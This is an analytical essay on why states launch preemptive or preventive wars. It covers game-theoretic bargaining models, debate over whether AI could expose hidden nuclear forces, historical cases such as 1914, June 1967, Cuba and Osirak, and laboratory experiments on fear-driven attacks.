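If γ = 0.2, δ = 0.9, the defeated rival's resources are worth 0.5 a year to the winner, and the war costs the winner 0.1 a year, then *w* is 1.45. When arms take a tenth of each state's resources, a state attacks only if its chance of winning is above about 63%. When arms take half, the threshold falls to 38%, because the peace a state gives up by attacking is worth less.

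To support the argument, Bressler and colleagues describe Japan's century of civil war, which ended once new weapons and military organisation let three successive warlords conquer and hold large areas. But the model has only two states, so a single war ends all rivalry. In a world of many states, the winner would probably have to keep its army. In the model, the winner gets everything from then on and the loser gets nothing. Averaging the two outcomes may be a reasonable way to measure what a state can expect before a war, but the average hides how badly the loser fares. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, because governments have often overestimated how easy it would be to attack. Iraq expected a quick victory over Iran in 1980, but the war lasted eight years.

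Nuclear retaliation changes the result because even the winner suffers heavy losses. If the winner's losses rise from 0.1 to 1 a year in the example, attacking is not worthwhile at either level of arms, however likely victory is. If a small hidden force can inflict those losses, the two states can have the peace of a strong defence without paying for large armies. This is close to what Waltz hoped for, as long as the force stays hidden.

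### Whether AI will find the hidden forces

People have predicted the end of mutual assured destruction before. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars said in 2006 that it was ending and were still saying so seventeen years later. AI was already a concern in 2018, when Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* reported a RAND warning about the effect of even modest improvements in tracking an enemy's missiles. The dispute intensified in 2025 and 2026, as more people took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans.

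Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, set out both sides of whether AI could find submarines and mobile missiles in an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide. But AI might combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and from satellites that detect a submarine's wake. On land, AI could search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. There are too few human analysts to do this well.

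Winter-Levy and Lalwani nonetheless expect deterrence to survive. A state can hide its weapons with cheap measures, such as playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers or covering roads with netting. An attacker also has to find all the weapons at once, since a single missed submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines has only a 35% chance of locating all ten. Even with a 99% chance for each, it would miss at least one about a tenth of the time.

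The attacker's attempts may not succeed or fail independently, though. A new sensor that reveals one submarine might reveal the whole fleet, and a decoy that fools the attacker once might fool it every time. The attacker's real chance could be much better or much worse than 35%, and it would struggle to know which.

Fearon relies more on the attacker's uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would succeed than on any particular technical obstacle. Such a strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. He doesn't see how even a superintelligent system could give a trustworthy estimate of the odds. States could also move their weapons somewhere harder to reach. Fearon relays a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow.

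Pimpale replies that these obstacles have held mainly because overcoming them cost too much. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends stopping them. If AI does most of the engineering and the price of an interceptor falls to $100,000, the defender has the cost advantage. He thinks that by the mid-2030s a country with a large lead in AI could afford dense networks of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, plus tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived, while a country that lagged behind would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

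This is a serious answer to the claim that a new decoy will counter every new sensor, because it explains why one side might fall behind. It is a weaker answer to Fearon's argument about testing. Cheap satellites would let the leading country watch more of the ocean, but its president would still have to risk several cities on an untested operation. Pimpale's forecast also depends on large savings in design and paperwork making the finished weapons much cheaper, but much of the spending at the two launch companies he examines goes to materials and manual work.

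How much certainty an attacker needs is disputed. Winter-Levy describes an academic view that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. US policy has long favoured damage limitation, which treats losing twenty cities as much worse than losing two. In a crisis, a government that holds the second view and already thinks war is close might be tempted to strike even if it expected to destroy only part of its rival's arsenal.

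The speed of change also matters. A rival can see new satellites going up and has years to respond, but it may not notice that the other side has become much better at analysing data it already collects. The rival could then be vulnerable for a time without knowing it. Not knowing would keep it from launching early out of fear, but would also leave it with no reason to move its submarines.

Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during an intense crisis. States may create that danger themselves by trying to keep their forces safe. Winter-Levy mentions driving missile trucks faster and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch in case the enemy cuts communications. Both measures help a force survive, which was Waltz's first requirement, but they make accidents and unauthorised launches more likely, which violates his third. Horowitz (2026),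 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the states least confident of surviving a first strike to take the greatest risks with AI in their own nuclear systems. Such a state might automate its early warning to save a few minutes, using software trained on simulated attacks because no real ones exist.

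## The case that shifting power, not weapons, causes the attack

The spiral and deterrence models explain why a government might prefer war to waiting, but not why it would prefer war to a settlement. War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that agree on each side's odds of winning would both do better to divide what they are disputing in line with those odds than to fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that any account of war between rational governments has to explain what stops them from settling. Part of his answer is that a state whose power is about to grow can't make a promise its rival would believe.

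### Why a deal should exist

Fearon imagines two parties with $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth an average of $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The model requires only two parties that could fight over something both want, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied it to humans and AI systems.

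Two sides with unequal power can still reach a deal that both prefer to war, but the stronger side will get more. A side with a 90% chance of winning would expect $70 from war, while its rival would expect to lose $10, so both would do better with a split of $80 to $20.

Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon replies that governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser would still have an army and might refuse to hand over the prize.

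Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments fail to settle. One is that each knows things the other doesn't and has reason to bluff. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed its claims of strength, and revealing its war plan would have ruined the plan.

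The other reason for war is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it. Powell thinks scholars have relied too much on bluffing and ignorance to explain war. Britain, for example, went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it had concluded that it could not accept his demands.

### When a first-strike advantage rules out every deal

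Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A wins a war with probability f if it strikes first, and with a lower probability g if B strikes first. War reduces A's payoff by c and B's by k. Under a peaceful deal, A gets a share x and B gets the rest.

- A can get f − c by striking first, so it keeps the deal only if x is at least f − c.
- B can get 1 − g − k by striking first, so it keeps the deal only if 1 − x is at least that much. This means x can be no more than g + k.

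A share that satisfies both exists only if f − c is no larger than g + k, which gives

f − g ≤ c + k

A deal can therefore hold only if the first-strike advantage is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. If f = 0.7, g = 0.4 and war costs each side 0.1, no deal holds, because A demands at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.5.

Both sides may still prefer a deal to war. Suppose A would win with probability 0.55 if both attacked at once. That war would be worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, so both would be better off giving A 0.55 of the prize and B 0.45. But each could do better than this deal by attacking first, which would be worth 0.6 to A or 0.5 to B, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The odds alone make a surprise attack tempting, even if neither side is unusually eager for conquest.

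If the threat of retaliation raised each side's loss from war to 0.2, A would accept 0.5 and B would let A have up to 0.6, so a deal could hold again.

Fearon's condition applies only when going first improves a state's chance of winning. If going first only reduces the attacker's losses, the range of deals shrinks but doesn't vanish. Weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely may even discourage war, if governments care most about survival.

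He doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out every deal. In July 1914 European leaders placed an extremely high value on moving first, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage leaves fewer workable deals, which makes a bluff or a misjudgement more likely to end in war.

Fearon also doubts that two states in an assurance game would fight if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. Baliga and Sjöström's later model is consistent with this, because the governments in it are unsure of each other's preferences.

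### When a rival will be stronger later

A preventive attack does not require a first-strike advantage. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". Fearon considers preventive motives more common and more important than preemptive ones, but he points out that a rising state should want to make concessions to avert an attack while it is weak, so a complete explanation has to show why it can't do so.

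Suppose A is strong today but declining, and B is rising. A prize worth 1 becomes available every year, and A values next year's prize at nine-tenths of this year's. The whole stream of prizes is then worth 10 to A. The winner of a war takes the prize every year from then on. War costs A 0.5 once, and A would win today with probability 0.6. So war now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5

The most B can offer A this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year A would win a war with probability q, and B would set the terms. B would leave A just enough to stop it from fighting, which is 10q − 0.5. A discounts that by 0.9 because it is a year away, so peace is worth at most

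1 + 0.9(10q − 0.5) = 0.55 + 9q

War is better for A when 5.5 is greater than 0.55 + 9q, so A attacks once it expects q to fall below 0.55. An expected drop from 0.60 to 0.54 is enough.

A promise could prevent this war if A believed it. Suppose A expects q to be 0.5. If B gave A 0.56 of the prize every year, peace would be worth 5.6 to A and 4.4 to B. War today would be worth 5.5 to A and, if B also lost 0.5 from fighting, 3.5 to B, so both would prefer the deal. But next year war would be worth only 4.5 to A, so B could cut A's share to 0.45 and A would have to accept. A expects this, so it attacks now.

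A understands B's motives perfectly and need not think B will ever attack. Fearon says the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over the price of oil.

The threshold depends on who sets the later terms. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5, and A and B split the gain from avoiding it equally, A attacks only if it expects q to fall below 0.5.

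When B sets the terms, making war more costly protects B less than the deterrence model implies. If war cost A 4 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall only from 0.55 to about 0.51. The higher cost makes war less attractive to A today, but it also weakens A's threat to fight next year, so B can take more then. If war cost A 5 or more, A would never attack, because war would be worth no more to A than the single year's prize B could give it.

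### Powell's common cause

Powell argues that preemptive and preventive wars have the same cause. A state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, so waiting shifts power to the rival just as the rival's growth does. In both cases, war follows if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose war would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize, and both states value the future almost as much as the present. In Powell's model, a declining state then attacks if it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points. A deal is also impossible if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. These thresholds are higher than the one in the worked example partly because Powell lets the declining state make the offers.

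The same problem arises when a concession would change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. But Powell reports that Fearon later found this kind of bargaining causes war only if even the smallest possible concession abruptly changes the odds of winning, as handing over a mountain pass might. If a state can give up land in small pieces, it may keep conceding because no single piece is worth a war.

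Powell also finds, like Bressler and colleagues, that the cost of arms can lead to war without any shift in power. If two patient states spend 15% of their combined resources on arms, and a war would destroy 10%, at least one of them does better by fighting. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

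### Why an unfinished weapon can be more dangerous

If shifts in power cause war, a weapon can endanger its owner more while it is being built than after it is finished. Suppose B is building a weapon that will cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4. Before B finishes it, war is worth 5.5 to A and peace at most 4.15, so A attacks. Once the weapon is ready, war is worth 3.5 to A, and B can keep the peace by giving A slightly more than that. Fear of such a shift has motivated attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes, such as Israel's bombing of Osirak.

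The remedies from the earlier sections can then backfire. Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted each side to have forces that could survive a surprise attack. But if one side expects those forces to make its rival much stronger, it may attack before the forces are ready.

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own growth or transferring some of its new strength. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this practice as a way to reduce the rivals' incentive to attack.

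### Copeland's declining powers

In *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland (2000) argues that major wars are started by states that are dominant in military power but declining. In his view, a rising state has little reason to attack because it can get what it wants more easily and with smaller losses by waiting. Other theories blame a dominant state's greed or lust for power, or a rising challenger that wants the status the existing order denies it.

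In Copeland's theory, when there are several great powers, a declining state must be much stronger than each of the others to attack, since it may have to fight a coalition. When there are only two, it may attack even if it is only equal to its rival, and sometimes if it is weaker. War is more likely in both cases if leaders expect the decline to be deep and inevitable. They look at economic strength and long-term potential as well as armies, because a state with the best army may expect a rival with more people and industry to overtake it.

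As evidence, Copeland writes that German leaders started both world wars only after they saw that Germany was declining, and that declining powers brought on seven other major wars before 1900. Unlike Fearon, he assumes that states are uncertain about each other's future intentions. A declining state might therefore fear a later attack as well as a worse bargain.

Germany's behaviour in 1914 partly supports him. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He concludes that fear of decline made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

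A theory of how wars start should also explain how they end, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) found that no existing account of commitment problems did both. If A could not trust B's promises before the war, it is unclear why A should trust them afterwards, unless the fighting has destroyed B's ability to grow stronger.

### Why many shifts in power pass peacefully

A list of major wars cannot show how often declining states accept their decline. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tests the argument more broadly, using a statistical forecast of states' future power. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, its rival became more likely to start one against it. This doesn't mean most rising states are attacked. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a dissertation, notes that nations commonly rise and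 fall, and that large shifts in power do not always lead to war.

Whether a shift in power leads to an attack depends partly on its speed. In the worked example, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.4 in one year. If the same drop is spread over five years, at 0.04 a year, A never needs to attack, because B can keep the peace by giving A between 75% and 91% of the prize each year until the shift is over, and 35% after that. Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to provoke a preventive war are exceedingly rare.

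Governments also have to guess how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that earlier models predicted too much war because they left out this uncertainty. But uncertainty doesn't always make war less likely. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) finds that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous.

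Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that states choose to begin. They find that peace prevails if the rival can see such a programme perfectly. In the worked example, A would attack if it saw B start building the weapon that cuts A's chance of winning to 0.4. B would get 3.5 from that war but could get 4.5 by leaving the balance as it is, so it has no reason to start building.

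If B can hide the programme, it may hope to finish before A notices. A knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose A can't tell whether B is building the weapon, and A's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.6 if B isn't. Even if B gives A the whole of this year's prize, A does better by attacking once it puts the chance of a secret programme above 25%. If A's estimates are accurate, three out of four of the states it attacks at that threshold will have no secret programme.

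## How often fear of being attacked has started a war

Very few wars have begun with a preemptive attack, although Cold War strategists worried a great deal about the possibility. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. According to the Carnegie Council, he found just three in a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

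Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, gives a best estimate that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23 wars, were preemptive or preventive. That is much higher than Reiter's count of three, which would be about 4% of the same list. Lindley counted any war in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His data don't show how close a threat was, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones, and most of the 23 may have been preventive.

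Lindley's method would miss a state that wanted to change the existing order but attacked out of fear. Still, many of the attackers he did count seem to have been desperate. He found that together they had less than half the power of the states they attacked, while the attackers that wanted to change the existing order had at least twice the power of their victims.

RAND, citing Reiter, suggests that preemption is rare partly because a state planning an attack usually hides its plans, so its victim seldom gets enough warning to strike first. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* agrees with Fearon that the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the costs of war. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) found only mixed support for Jervis's broader claim that war is more likely when attack has the advantage.

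### The dispute over 1914

The First World War is the most disputed case on Reiter's list. In the account that shaped Cold War strategy, the great powers' war plans depended on rapid mobilisation, so none of them could safely let a rival mobilise first. Each army's precautions prompted the others to take their own, which led to a war that, in the most extreme version of this account, nobody wanted.

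Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, writes that most historians now think the First World War resulted from deliberate political choices that mobilisation schedules alone did not determine. RAND calls the July crisis a classic case of preemption, but it also lists Germany's war against Russia as preventive. Both labels could be right, because Germany's fear of a two-front war made speed valuable, and its fear of Russia's growth was a reason not to wait.

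China's case is also doubtful, because it joined a war already under way. In October 1950 American-led forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Historians still argue over how much Mao feared an invasion of China and how much he wanted to drive the Americans out of Korea.

Gavin thinks Schelling and his colleagues misread other wars too. They took Pearl Harbor as the model of a surprise attack, but American leaders had expected a war with Japan for months. They had demanded that Japan give up its gains in Southeast Asia and its holdings in China, and both governments understood that these demands made war very likely. Only the target surprised American leaders, who had thought an attack on the Philippines more likely. The signs that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union in 1941 had also been clear for months. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth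 century, between the British and French navies, did not lead to war between the two countries.

Schelling's arithmetic still holds for any two sides with the payoffs he assumed, but these examples suggest that governments seldom face those payoffs without a serious political quarrel. Even when a quarrel makes war likely, exposed forces can still influence who attacks first. Japan, for example, went to war for political reasons and began by bombing the US fleet at anchor in Pearl Harbor.

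Gavin also points out that Schelling sometimes wanted to use the fear he warned about. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, he advised Kennedy that any American use of nuclear weapons should aim to make Soviet leaders see a greater risk, and that destroying the targets was incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that after a few such exchanges one side would decide to launch a first strike.

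### June 1967, step by step

When Israel attacked Egypt in June 1967, both air forces were badly exposed. Egypt's aircraft stood in the open, without concrete shelters. Israel had only a few air bases, and Egyptian planes based in Sinai could reach them in minutes.

- **13 May:** Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. The report was false.
- **14–18 May:** Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved troops into Sinai and told the UN peacekeepers there to leave. Israel began to call up its reserves.
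- **22 May:** Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had long said it would treat this as an act of war.
- **28 May:** A divided Israeli cabinet decided to give American diplomacy more time.
- **30 May:** Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.
- **4 June:** The Israeli cabinet voted to attack.
- **5 June:** Israel sent nearly all its combat aircraft against Egypt's airfields, keeping only about a dozen to defend its own. Within hours it had destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

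Israel's generals believed that whoever struck first would control the air, and they pressed the government not to wait. Egyptian flights over Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona added to the alarm. Waiting was also expensive, because Israel's army consisted largely of reservists and the economy could not do without them for long.

It is much less clear that Egypt was about to attack. The head of its armed forces, Abdel Hakim Amer, had prepared an air attack for 27 May, but Nasser called it off. In late May President Johnson told Israel's foreign minister that American intelligence saw no sign of an imminent attack and expected Israel to win even if one came. On 2 June Nasser warned his commanders that Israel would probably strike within days. He chose to let it strike first so that Egypt would not look like the aggressor. Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet that voted for war,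 said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

Whether the war was preemptive depends on what Israeli leaders believed, and they disagreed. Some expected an attack within days. Others thought Israel had to break the blockade, or feared that its neighbours would see further restraint as weakness. Those would have been reasons to fight even if Israel's aircraft had been safe from attack. The exposed airfields explain how the war began better than why Israel chose to fight. They may still have affected that choice, because the cabinet might have kept waiting if its air force could not have promised such a quick victory.

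Nasser's decision also counts against the idea that vulnerable forces push both sides to strike first. He expected an attack and his aircraft were easy targets, but he held back because he thought striking first would do too much political damage. Israel also chose not to strike first in 1973.

### Cuba in 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States planned an attack on Cuba because of missiles that the Soviet Union had sent there partly to protect the island. The United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Khrushchev wanted to deter another invasion. He also wanted to make up for the large American lead in long-range missiles, and putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was a cheap way to do it.

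An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. When Kennedy and his advisers met two days later, they leaned towards bombing the sites before the missiles were ready to fire. RAND counts Cuba among the preventive cases because the threat was a nuclear base close to the United States, not an attack that anyone thought imminent. The danger of preemption arose during the crisis, once American forces were on alert and each side had to consider whether the other was about to fire.

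Kennedy had other reasons to hold back besides the Air Force's refusal to guarantee that it would destroy every missile. He expected the Soviets to respond to an attack on Cuba by moving against West Berlin. His brother Robert compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor and argued that the United States should not do that to a small country. The advisers also found an alternative to attacking, a naval blockade, which put pressure on Khrushchev and gave him time to back down. Kennedy could still order an air strike later, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept recommending that he do so.

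On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy pledged not to invade and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. Each leader could therefore show that he had gained some protection from the other.

Kennedy's caution was even more valuable than he knew, because American intelligence had badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that they had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. An article from NDU Press (2016), however, considers whether Kennedy exaggerated the threat from the missiles and argues that, if he did, the crisis may have been the greatest unnecessary risk in American history.

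### Fear without anything to gain

Real governments usually have several reasons to fight, so it is hard to tell how much fear alone contributes to their decision. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a laboratory game in which attacking could never make a player richer. Two strangers at separate computers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds during which either could attack by pressing a button. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money. The first to press lost 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 and could no longer strike back.

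Almost half of the players pressed the button. In another version, only one player in each pair had a working button, and just one of 26 used it. Players with a working button could hurt a stranger out of spite in either version, but they had reason to fear an attack only when the other player's button worked too. Most of the attacks therefore seem to have come from fear, and very few from spite. The game can't show how fear compares with greed, since players couldn't profit by attacking.

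With these payoffs, a little suspicion is enough to make a player press. Let p be the chance that the other player presses, and suppose that if both press, each is equally likely to be faster.

- Waiting is worth 1,500 − 1,000p on average.
- Pressing is worth 1,400(1 − p) + 950p, which comes to 1,400 − 450p.

Pressing is better if the chance that the other player will press is above about 18%. Almost half of the players pressed, so those who feared an attack were right to. Pressing was worth about 1,175 yen on average, and waiting about 1,000 yen. The players could all have kept 1,500 yen if they had trusted each other.

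*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a follow-up experiment in which an attack did less harm. 176 students in Japan played with 1,000 yen each. Pressing the button still cost 100 yen, but the victim lost only 500. By the same calculation, pressing was now worthwhile only if the other player was more than 33% likely to press, up from 18%. Only 19.3% of the students pressed, so those who did would have earned more on average by waiting.

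The experimenters had also sorted the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other. Men attacked more often than women, at 30% against 5%. In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) found that players in a group version of the game felt intense fear when facing a possible attack but were no more likely to strike.

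Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, gave players more time to learn about each other. Two players built up earnings over many rounds, and in any round one could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, would earn much less from then on, and could never retaliate. The attacker gained no money. They compared four versions of the game to separate spite, the fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but players were very afraid of it in others. In some conditions, up to 80% of players struck. Trust between players made hostility much less common.

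Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to this game. In each of 12 rounds, a player could buy one "rocket" for 1 Australian dollar. A strike cost 1.50 dollars and worked only if the attacker had more rockets. If both players had the same number, a strike ruined both, as in mutual assured destruction.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
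| Both start with no rockets and can see each other's total | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Neither can see the other's total | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When rocket totals were visible, 17 pairs became unequal at some point. The player who was ahead struck at once in nine of them and later in four more. Hiding the totals nearly stopped the attacks, although players bought about as many rockets as before. Players who could not tell whether a strike would work usually did not try one. Trade also discouraged attacks, because a player who struck gave up all future gains from bargaining.

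Not every strike in this version came from fear. A player with a lead could pay $1.50 once to avoid the cost of staying ahead for the rest of the game, a motive closer to prevention. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied that motive directly and found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit to a deal.

These experiments are good evidence that fear alone can lead to an attack, but they are a poor guide to how often it would lead a government to attack. The players were mostly students risking small sums, and in the button game almost all those who pressed did so within the first second. By contrast, the Israeli cabinet argued for three weeks before attacking in 1967, and in the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy had 13 days, a staff of advisers, and a way to write to Khrushchev.

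### What a short list of wars can prove

Preemptive wars may be rare because leaders see the danger and avoid it. Kennedy chose a blockade partly for this reason, and both superpowers spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos. If those precautions kept preemptive wars rare, the danger was manageable but may still have been large.

This objection is more convincing for the Cold War than for earlier periods. Nobody in the nineteenth century had a theory of crisis stability, yet Lindley finds that only 15% to 18% of the major wars between 1815 and 1900 were preemptive or preventive. His figure for the years after 1945 is 30% to 39%.

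The list may also be too short. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that people may forget successful cases, because a first strike can destroy the evidence of the threat that prompted it. If Israel had waited in 1967 and Egypt had never attacked, historians would know more about Nasser's intentions than they do now.

A count of preemptive wars also doesn't measure how likely a crisis is to end in one. Suppose that only six crises in a century involved two frightened rivals with exposed forces, and that three of them ended in preemptive wars. Those three would be a tiny share of all wars, but a government in a seventh such crisis would have good reason to worry. To estimate that risk, historians would need a list of the times when leaders feared a first strike, including those that ended without war.

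RAND's case studies are a small step in that direction, because they include attacks that governments considered and rejected. In eight of them, a government considered attacking another state between 1945 and 2002. Four of those attacks went ahead: Israel's in 1956, 1967 and 1981, and the American invasion of Grenada in 1983. But RAND chose these cases for their lessons, and most were preventive, so we can't use them to estimate a rate for preemption.

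The record is good enough to reject the idea that mutual fear is a common cause of war. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear crises, because there have been so few. If there had been 20 crises in which each side feared a first strike, and each crisis carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all 20 without a nuclear war would be about 36%. Even if the danger had been 14% each time, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through all 20.

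## Attacks on weapons and AI programmes before they mature

A state needs time to build a deterrent, and a rival may attack before it is ready. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks between 1941 and the early 2010s on nuclear facilities in countries that did not yet have the bomb. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos targeted a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Israel carried out the only two surprise attacks on countries it was not already fighting: the raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007.

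Governments have also seriously considered attacks that they never carried out. Fuhrmann's examples include these:

| When | Who considered attacking | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China's nuclear plants |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant |
| 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 | India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta |
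| 1984 | Pakistan | Nuclear installations in India |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea's nuclear plants |

Some of these came close. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta and called it off at the last minute.

### Which programmes rivals attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) compares strikes on nuclear programmes, and serious plans for them, from 1941 to 2000 with the far more common cases in which a state left another's programme alone. An attack or a plan was more likely if the two states had already fought each other, if the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and if the two had different foreign policy interests. Every non-nuclear state that was struck was undemocratic, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, also built the bomb or considered it.

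The result on past fighting is statistically strong: in the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. A team that reran their data and code in 2020 got the same number. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the pattern would hold in new cases, and there are few past cases.

A shift in power can therefore bring on a preventive attack only between states that might fight each other. A British bomb changed the balance between Britain and the United States, but nobody in Washington would have considered bombing British reactors in the early 1950s. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants either, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

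Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred attackers, so conventional forces may not protect a nuclear programme until it is finished. Some individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. Fuhrmann writes that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean plants partly because it expected the consequences of an attack to be too severe, and that India held back partly for fear of condemnation. When Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb al Kibar in 2007, he thought the Air Force could do it easily but refused because he expected "severe blowback".

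Some of the conflict may arise because the data set includes serious plans as well as strikes. Fear of retaliation might do little to stop a threatened government from planning a strike but much to stop it from launching one.

### Osirak and what came after

Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, which France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful purposes only. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, applied safeguards, which are inspections and accounting meant to catch any diversion of material to weapons. But a research reactor can also make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Saddam Hussein's government kept making hostile statements about Israel, so the safeguards did not reassure the Israelis.

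Israel suggested to Iran as early as 1977 that they jointly strike Iraq's nuclear sites. Iran wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Within days, Iranian aircraft hit the Osirak reactor but did little damage. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed.

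Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from new Iraqi sources that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises her account: Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting before the raid, with little steady political support for a weapon, and the reactor was badly suited to making one.

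The raid forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. But Braut-Hegghammer finds that a decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The new programme was also harder to hit. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped the bombing partly because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can push a programme underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security.

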